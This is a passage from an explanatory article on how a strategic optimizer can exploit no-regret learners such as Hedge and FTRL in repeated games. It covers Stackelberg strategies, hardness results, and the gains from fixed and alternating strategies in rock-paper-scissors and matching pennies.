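These theorems protect a learner only from an optimizer that needs a near-best plan in every large game. The hard games must also be very long. With Hedge's usual learning rate, the travelling salesman construction for a million rounds has only ten cities, and a computer can easily try all 362,880 round trips. A hundred cities would take a trillion rounds. The 2026 construction needs more than 600 million rounds for a graph with 100 vertices.

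Assos and colleagues explain why such proofs need the game to grow with T. If the number of actions grows much more slowly than any power of T, a planner whose running time is polynomial in T has enough time to try exponentially many combinations of actions. For very small games there are also direct solutions. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, work out the optimizer's best play against Hedge in zero-sum games with two actions per player. (Efficient plans also exist for larger zero-sum games.)

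Even in a large game, the optimizer can quickly calculate lower and upper limits on what it can earn. The lower limit is the Stackelberg value, as long as the learner has low regret and no weakly dominated actions. The upper limit is the most that the optimizer could earn per round against the no-regret learner that suits it best, and Brown and colleagues give a linear program for calculating it. In the game with Left, Mid and Right and e = 0.1, the limits are 0 and 1.048. An optimizer that found the single switch by trial and error would earn 0.9 and know that no other plan could earn over 17% more.

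The two limits are less helpful in the hard games. The Stackelberg value of the game built from an N-vertex graph is 1/(2N + 4), which goes to zero as the graph grows, while the best plan for a graph with a large independent set earns at least about 1/(6r) per round. Nearly all of that payoff comes from changing strategy over time, and the optimizer cannot reliably find the right changes.

The alarms work because the learner's payoffs have exactly the right proportions, which real payoffs may not have. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much random noise in the payoffs the result can withstand. They also leave open whether planning is hard against online gradient descent, which is not mean-based, and whether it remains hard when the game has no fixed end.

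### When the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs

So far the optimizer has known the learner's payoff table. Without it, no amount of computing power lets the optimizer calculate the scores or even its own Stackelberg strategy, so it must test different mixtures on the learner.

Each test is slow against a mean-based learner because the optimizer has to shift the average of its play over the whole history. If Up has made up 10% of the rounds so far and the optimizer wants to see the response to 90%, it has to play Up alone for eight times as many rounds as have already passed. Brown and colleagues show that if Q such tests would be enough to find a nearly optimal Stackelberg strategy, the optimizer can find one against any learner whose regret stays low throughout the game. The number of rounds this takes may grow exponentially with Q, but it grows only polynomially against learners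 that also have low regret over every shorter stretch of the game, such as those using online gradient descent.

They also prove that in the games with safe actions described earlier, an optimizer facing a certain mean-based learner needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of the optimizer's actions. In shorter games, the learner's long memory keeps the optimizer from earning even what a fixed strategy could bring.

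*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) therefore gives the optimizer a more modest goal, which is to find a *local* Stackelberg strategy, a mixture that no small change can improve by much. More precisely, no mixture within distance δ of it may earn more than εδ above it when the learner best responds. The optimizer can make small changes quickly. For example, moving the share of Up in the history from 50% to 51% takes only about 2% more rounds.

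The optimizer's mixtures divide into regions according to the learner's best response. Within a region the optimizer's payoff changes smoothly, but it can jump at a border. The algorithm moves to the best point of the current region, looks for neighbouring regions, and switches to one with a higher payoff. Some regions can be so thin that random probing would almost never find them. The algorithm therefore finds them one at a time and continues each search only where all the regions found so far meet, which leaves fewer directions to check with each one found.

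Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game if no region is too thin and the borders are not too close together. The number is exponential in 1/ε, and they show that this is unavoidable.

A local optimum can be much worse than the Stackelberg strategy. In the Up and Down game with a Stackelberg value of 2.5, suppose the history contains 80% Up. The learner plays Left, and the optimizer earns 0.8 per round. More Up raises this towards 1 and less Up lowers it, so a local search ends at Up in every round, which is the Nash equilibrium. To make the learner move to Right, the optimizer would have to reduce the share of Up to 50%, accepting lower payoffs until the learner switched. In *security games*, however, where a defender divides guards among targets and an attacker then picks one, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that a local optimum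 gives the defender as much as the global one.

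## 2024 to 2026: the small gains that remain in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, low regret is enough to protect the learner from losses that grow in proportion to T. Whatever the optimizer plays, its total over T rounds satisfies

$$\text{optimizer's total} \;\le\; VT + \mathrm{Reg},$$

where V is the game's value (in these games the same as the Stackelberg value) and Reg is the learner's regret.

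No mixture can guarantee the optimizer more than V per round, so the learner has some action that holds the optimizer's average mixture over the whole game to V or less. If the learner had played that action throughout, it would have lost at most VT. Its actual loss exceeds this by at most its regret. Because the game is zero-sum, the optimizer therefore gains at most VT plus the learner's regret.

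The last step fails when the players' interests are not opposed. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, the learner finished with a payoff of 0 and no regret, but this did not limit the optimizer to fewer than 900 points, because the optimizer's points came from a separate payoff table.

The optimizer can always secure VT with a *max-min strategy*, a mixture that earns at least V per round against anything the learner does. Its total payoff is at most VT + Reg, so it can gain only a sublinear amount beyond VT. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this gain equals the learner's regret minus T times the amount by which the optimizer's average mixture falls short of guaranteeing V. To gain anything, the optimizer must therefore stay close to a max-min strategy on average.

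In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, V is 0 and the max-min strategy plays each action a third of the time. An optimizer that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each can guarantee only −0.1 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, that shortfall adds up to 1,000 points, while the regret of a Hedge learner with η = 0.01 is at most 160.

### What a fixed strategy gains from a slow learner

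Assos and colleagues worked out in 2024 how much of this amount an optimizer can take from Hedge. They start with an idealized learner that updates its probabilities continuously instead of once per round. The sum of Hedge's weights, W, then grows at a rate that matches the learner's payoff exactly, without the extra term from Hoeffding's inequality. With N learner actions, the optimizer's total is

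$$\frac{\ln N - \ln W_{\text{end}}}{\eta},$$

and the final sum of weights depends only on the final scores. The order of the optimizer's moves makes no difference, so some fixed mixture is as good as any time-varying plan. No plan earns more than VT + (ln N)/η.

If the optimizer plays a max-min strategy to which the learner has k best responses, the weights of all other actions eventually become negligible. The optimizer's gain over VT then approaches

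$$\frac{\ln (N/k)}{\eta}.$$

In rock-paper-scissors this gain is zero, because all three learner actions earn 0 against an even mixture and the learner cannot make a mistake. But suppose the learner has a fourth action, Forfeit, which always loses 1 point. A Hedge learner starts by playing Forfeit a quarter of the time and needs a few hundred rounds to give it up. With η = 0.01, this earns the optimizer ln(4/3)/0.01, or about 29 points.

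The size of the learner's mistake does not affect the optimizer's total gain. If playing Forfeit lost the learner only 0.1, the optimizer would earn a tenth as much each time the learner played it, but the learner would take ten times as long to abandon it. When there are several max-min strategies, the optimizer should choose one with the fewest best responses.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result in April 2026 to FTRL learners with a constant learning rate and a penalty that adds up one term per action. They describe the gain from a fixed max-min strategy as being of order

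$$\frac{\text{number of suboptimal learner actions}}{\eta}.$$

This is accurate for a fixed game as η varies, but it does not mean that twice as many bad actions double the gain. Against Hedge, 1,000 versions of Forfeit would earn the optimizer about 580 points, only 20 times as much as one version, because the formula contains a logarithm.

### What alternation gains from a learner that keeps adjusting

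A real learner updates only once per round, so the optimizer can act before the learner has finished reacting. In rock-paper-scissors without Forfeit, the optimizer can use this delay against a Hedge learner with η = 0.01 by playing rock, scissors and paper in turn.

| Round | Learner's scores for rock, paper, scissors | Optimizer plays | Optimizer earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | 0 |
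| 2 | 0, 1, −1 | Scissors | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 1, 0, −1 | Paper | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | 0 |

After the optimizer plays rock, the learner leans slightly towards paper, so the optimizer plays scissors. The learner then leans towards rock, and the optimizer plays paper. This levels the learner's scores for the three moves, and the cycle can restart. Each three-round cycle earns the optimizer about 0.01 points, which adds up to 33 points over 10,000 rounds.

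Assos and colleagues prove that when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a Hedge learner can lose at most ηT/2 by updating in rounds instead of continuously, which is 50 points in this example. Their own example, matching pennies, nearly reaches that limit. The optimizer alternates between heads and tails, so the learner plays both with equal probability in one round and favors the wrong one in the next. The optimizer gains tanh(η)T/2, which is also 50 points to the nearest hundredth.

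In a general game, the optimizer splits a max-min strategy into two mixtures that average to it and plays them in alternate rounds. This requires two learner actions that are both best responses to the max-min strategy but give different payoffs against at least one action the optimizer plays. The learner then shifts weight back and forth between these two actions, always one round late, and the optimizer gains an amount of order ηT.

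Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that games with random payoffs usually meet this condition. With 30 actions per player, alternation is guaranteed a gain of order ηT in at least 99.8% of such games. Their theorem also covers other FTRL learners if η is small enough for both actions to keep some weight. But with three actions per player, the guaranteed gain against Hedge is less than a millionth of ηT, compared with a third of ηT in the cycle above.

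### Choosing the learning rate

In a game of T = 10,000 rounds, a learning rate of η = 0.01 balances the learner's slowness against its overreaction, because 1/η and ηT both equal 100, the square root of T.

In rock-paper-scissors with Forfeit, the optimizer gains in both ways if it simply repeats its cycle from the start.

| η | Gain from Forfeit | Gain from the cycle | Total | Hedge's regret bound |
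|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 288 | 3 | 291 | 1,391 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 33 | 62 | 189 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 338 | 341 | 514 |

The learner cannot make both gains small at once. Its best choice against this plan is η just below 0.01, and it still loses about 62 points. In a game of a million rounds, the matching choice is η = 0.001, and the optimizer gains about 620 points, which is ten times as much in total but a tenth as much per round.

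The two gains correspond to the two terms of Hedge's regret bound, (ln N)/η for slowness and ηT/2 for overreaction. An optimizer who knows the rule can gain a substantial share of the bound, a third in this example, so the bound is not just a result of cautious proof techniques.

### Penalties that drop bad actions

The penalty also affects how much the learner loses. In the game with Forfeit and η = 0.01, an FTRL learner that uses half the sum of squared probabilities as its penalty stops playing Forfeit after 34 rounds. Hedge always gives Forfeit some probability, because its penalty becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero.

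| | Hedge | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from Forfeit under a fixed strategy | 29 | 4 |
| Gain from the cycle in rock-paper-scissors | 33 | 100 |

The learner with the squared penalty plays Forfeit less but loses three times as much to the cycle, because its probabilities move three times as far when the scores are close. Part of this difference arises because the same η produces different speeds under different penalties. A Hedge learner with η = 0.03 would also lose about 100 points to the cycle, but it would still lose 10 points through Forfeit, compared with 4 for the learner with the squared penalty.

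Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also ask how much a learner must lose to get within ε of a best response, where the distance is the total probability it misplaces. If the optimizer alternates in the meantime, the learner's loss with Hedge grows like ln(1/ε) for any η. With the squared penalty, the loss stays bounded because the learner reaches a best response after finitely many rounds.

### The simulations

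Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis tested both strategies in three games: rock-paper-scissors, a small game in which two of the learner's four actions are suboptimal, and a random game with 30 actions per player. The learner had full feedback and used Hedge's penalty, the squared penalty, or a *Tsallis* penalty, which never drops an action but reduces its probability more slowly than Hedge does. They tried five learning rates between 1/T and 1.

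In rock-paper-scissors, the fixed strategy gained exactly nothing against any of the learners, but alternation gained something against all of them. In the other two games, the fixed strategy already gained something, and alternation increased that gain. The learner with the squared penalty gave up less than the others to the fixed strategy but tended to give up more to alternation, especially in the random game at the highest learning rate.

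The results were less clear with bandit feedback. The researchers ran each setting 500 times for 5,000 rounds, with learners that explored in 2% to 11% of rounds. The fixed strategy still gained in the two games with suboptimal actions. Alternation had no clear effect, and the median gain in rock-paper-scissors stayed close to zero at every learning rate.

This is unsurprising at moderate learning rates. The test alternated between two mixtures, one with 56% rock and one with 11%, which is a much weaker disturbance than the pure cycle. At η = 1/√T, the alternation would earn less than 3 points in 5,000 rounds even with full feedback, while chance typically moves the result by almost 60 points. But at η = 1, the gain with full feedback would be about 180 points, which should have been visible in the median, so the bandit learner's noisy estimates must have removed most of it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis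 lean slightly towards thinking that some gain survives on average, but they consider the question open.

### Noisy scores and a falling learning rate

In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis considered a learner that misjudges its scores and, as is common when T is unknown, lowers its learning rate over time. The optimizer knows the learner's rule but has to plan its moves without seeing the errors.

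A falling learning rate nearly eliminates the gain from a fixed strategy. In the game with Forfeit, a Hedge learner without noise that uses $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ learns fast enough at first that it almost stops playing Forfeit after a dozen rounds. Forfeit's deficit then grows faster than the rate falls, so the probability of Forfeit keeps shrinking. The optimizer earns less than 1 point in total from Forfeit, however long the game lasts.

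More generally, suppose the learning rate falls like $t^{-\rho}$ for some ρ between 0 and 1, and the errors have mean zero and finite variance. Then any fixed strategy chosen without regard to T gains at most a bounded amount against Hedge or the squared penalty. Tsallis penalties can be an exception. For the version in the simulations, the proven upper bound on the gain grows like ln T at ρ = 1/2 and faster at higher ρ.

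Alternation still works, because a learner with a positive learning rate keeps adjusting. Alternation gains on the order of the sum of the learning rates, or $T^{1-\rho}$. With $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ and no noise, the cycle in rock-paper-scissors earns about 66 points over 10,000 rounds. The general result requires the same kind of game as before, a learner that stays responsive, and a distribution of the learner's errors that changes little from one round to the next.

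The other active method exploits how the learner divides its play among equally good actions. Suppose the learner in rock-paper-scissors has two identical versions of rock. If the optimizer mixes evenly, all four of the learner's actions earn 0, so Hedge plays each a quarter of the time. The learner then plays rock in half of all rounds, and paper would earn the optimizer 0.25 per round. The learner would soon abandon rock if the optimizer always played paper, but the optimizer can add a little extra paper to its even mixture. As the learning rate falls, it can add more in total without changing the learner's behaviour much.

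The total amount of extra paper and the gain can both grow like $1/\eta_T$, where $\eta_T$ is the final learning rate. For a rate of $t^{-\rho}$, that is $T^{\rho}$. In the example, with $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the optimizer earns a little over 2 points in 10,000 rounds and about 22 in a million. The optimizer doesn't need to know $T$, but it has to know the mixture at which the learner settles on average, and some strategy must earn more than $V$ against that mixture. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no strategy earns more than $V$ against an even mixture, so the optimizer can't make this gain if the learner settles there.

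For both methods, the effect of noise depends on whether the errors stay in the scores. Fresh errors affect only the current reading of the scores and lose their influence as the learning rate falls. Errors that stay in the scores accumulate, and their total grows like the square root of t.

| Errors in the scores | Fixed strategy (Hedge or squared penalty) | Extra weight on a profitable action | Alternation |
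|---|---|---|---|
| None, or fresh in each round | Bounded | At least order $T^{\rho}$ | At least order $T^{1-\rho}$ |
| Accumulating, ρ of 1/2 or more | Bounded | At least order $T^{\rho}$ | At least order $T^{1-\rho}$, under a further condition on the errors |
| Accumulating, ρ below 1/2 | Bounded | At least order $T^{\rho}$ | Sometimes only order $\sqrt T$ |

When errors accumulate and ρ is below 1/2, the errors eventually outweigh the penalty. The learner then nearly always plays whichever of the equally good actions the accumulated errors favor most, and a single round by the optimizer seldom changes that choice. In matching pennies, no plan that ignores the realized errors can then gain more than order $\sqrt T$. Noise therefore gives the learner some protection but does not eliminate the optimizer's gain.

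### Pure actions are enough

Most of these strategies use mixtures, but the cycle of rock, scissors and paper uses only pure actions. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that pure actions are also enough in general to get gains of both orders from an FTRL learner with a constant learning rate.

The optimizer can match the guaranteed gain of a fixed mixture by multiplying each action's probability by T, rounding to whole numbers, and playing each action that many times in any order. Rounding reduces its gain by at most one point per action in the mixture. To achieve the gain of order ηT, it must also keep the actions in proportion throughout the game, so that no action is ever more than one round ahead of or behind its share. The cycle does this and earns 33 points, compared with about 4 for the two mixtures in the simulations. Pure actions separate the learner's scores more in each round than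 mixtures do, so the learner makes larger adjustments for the optimizer to exploit.

An even simpler method is to calculate the learner's probabilities each round and play the best response to them. This earns at least V per round, and since no plan can earn more than VT + Reg in total, the method falls short of the best plan by at most the learner's regret bound. In rock-paper-scissors against Hedge, it reproduces the cycle exactly if the optimizer breaks ties in favour of rock. An optimizer in a zero-sum game can therefore come close to the best plan without looking ahead, whereas in general games finding even a nearly optimal plan can be NP-hard.
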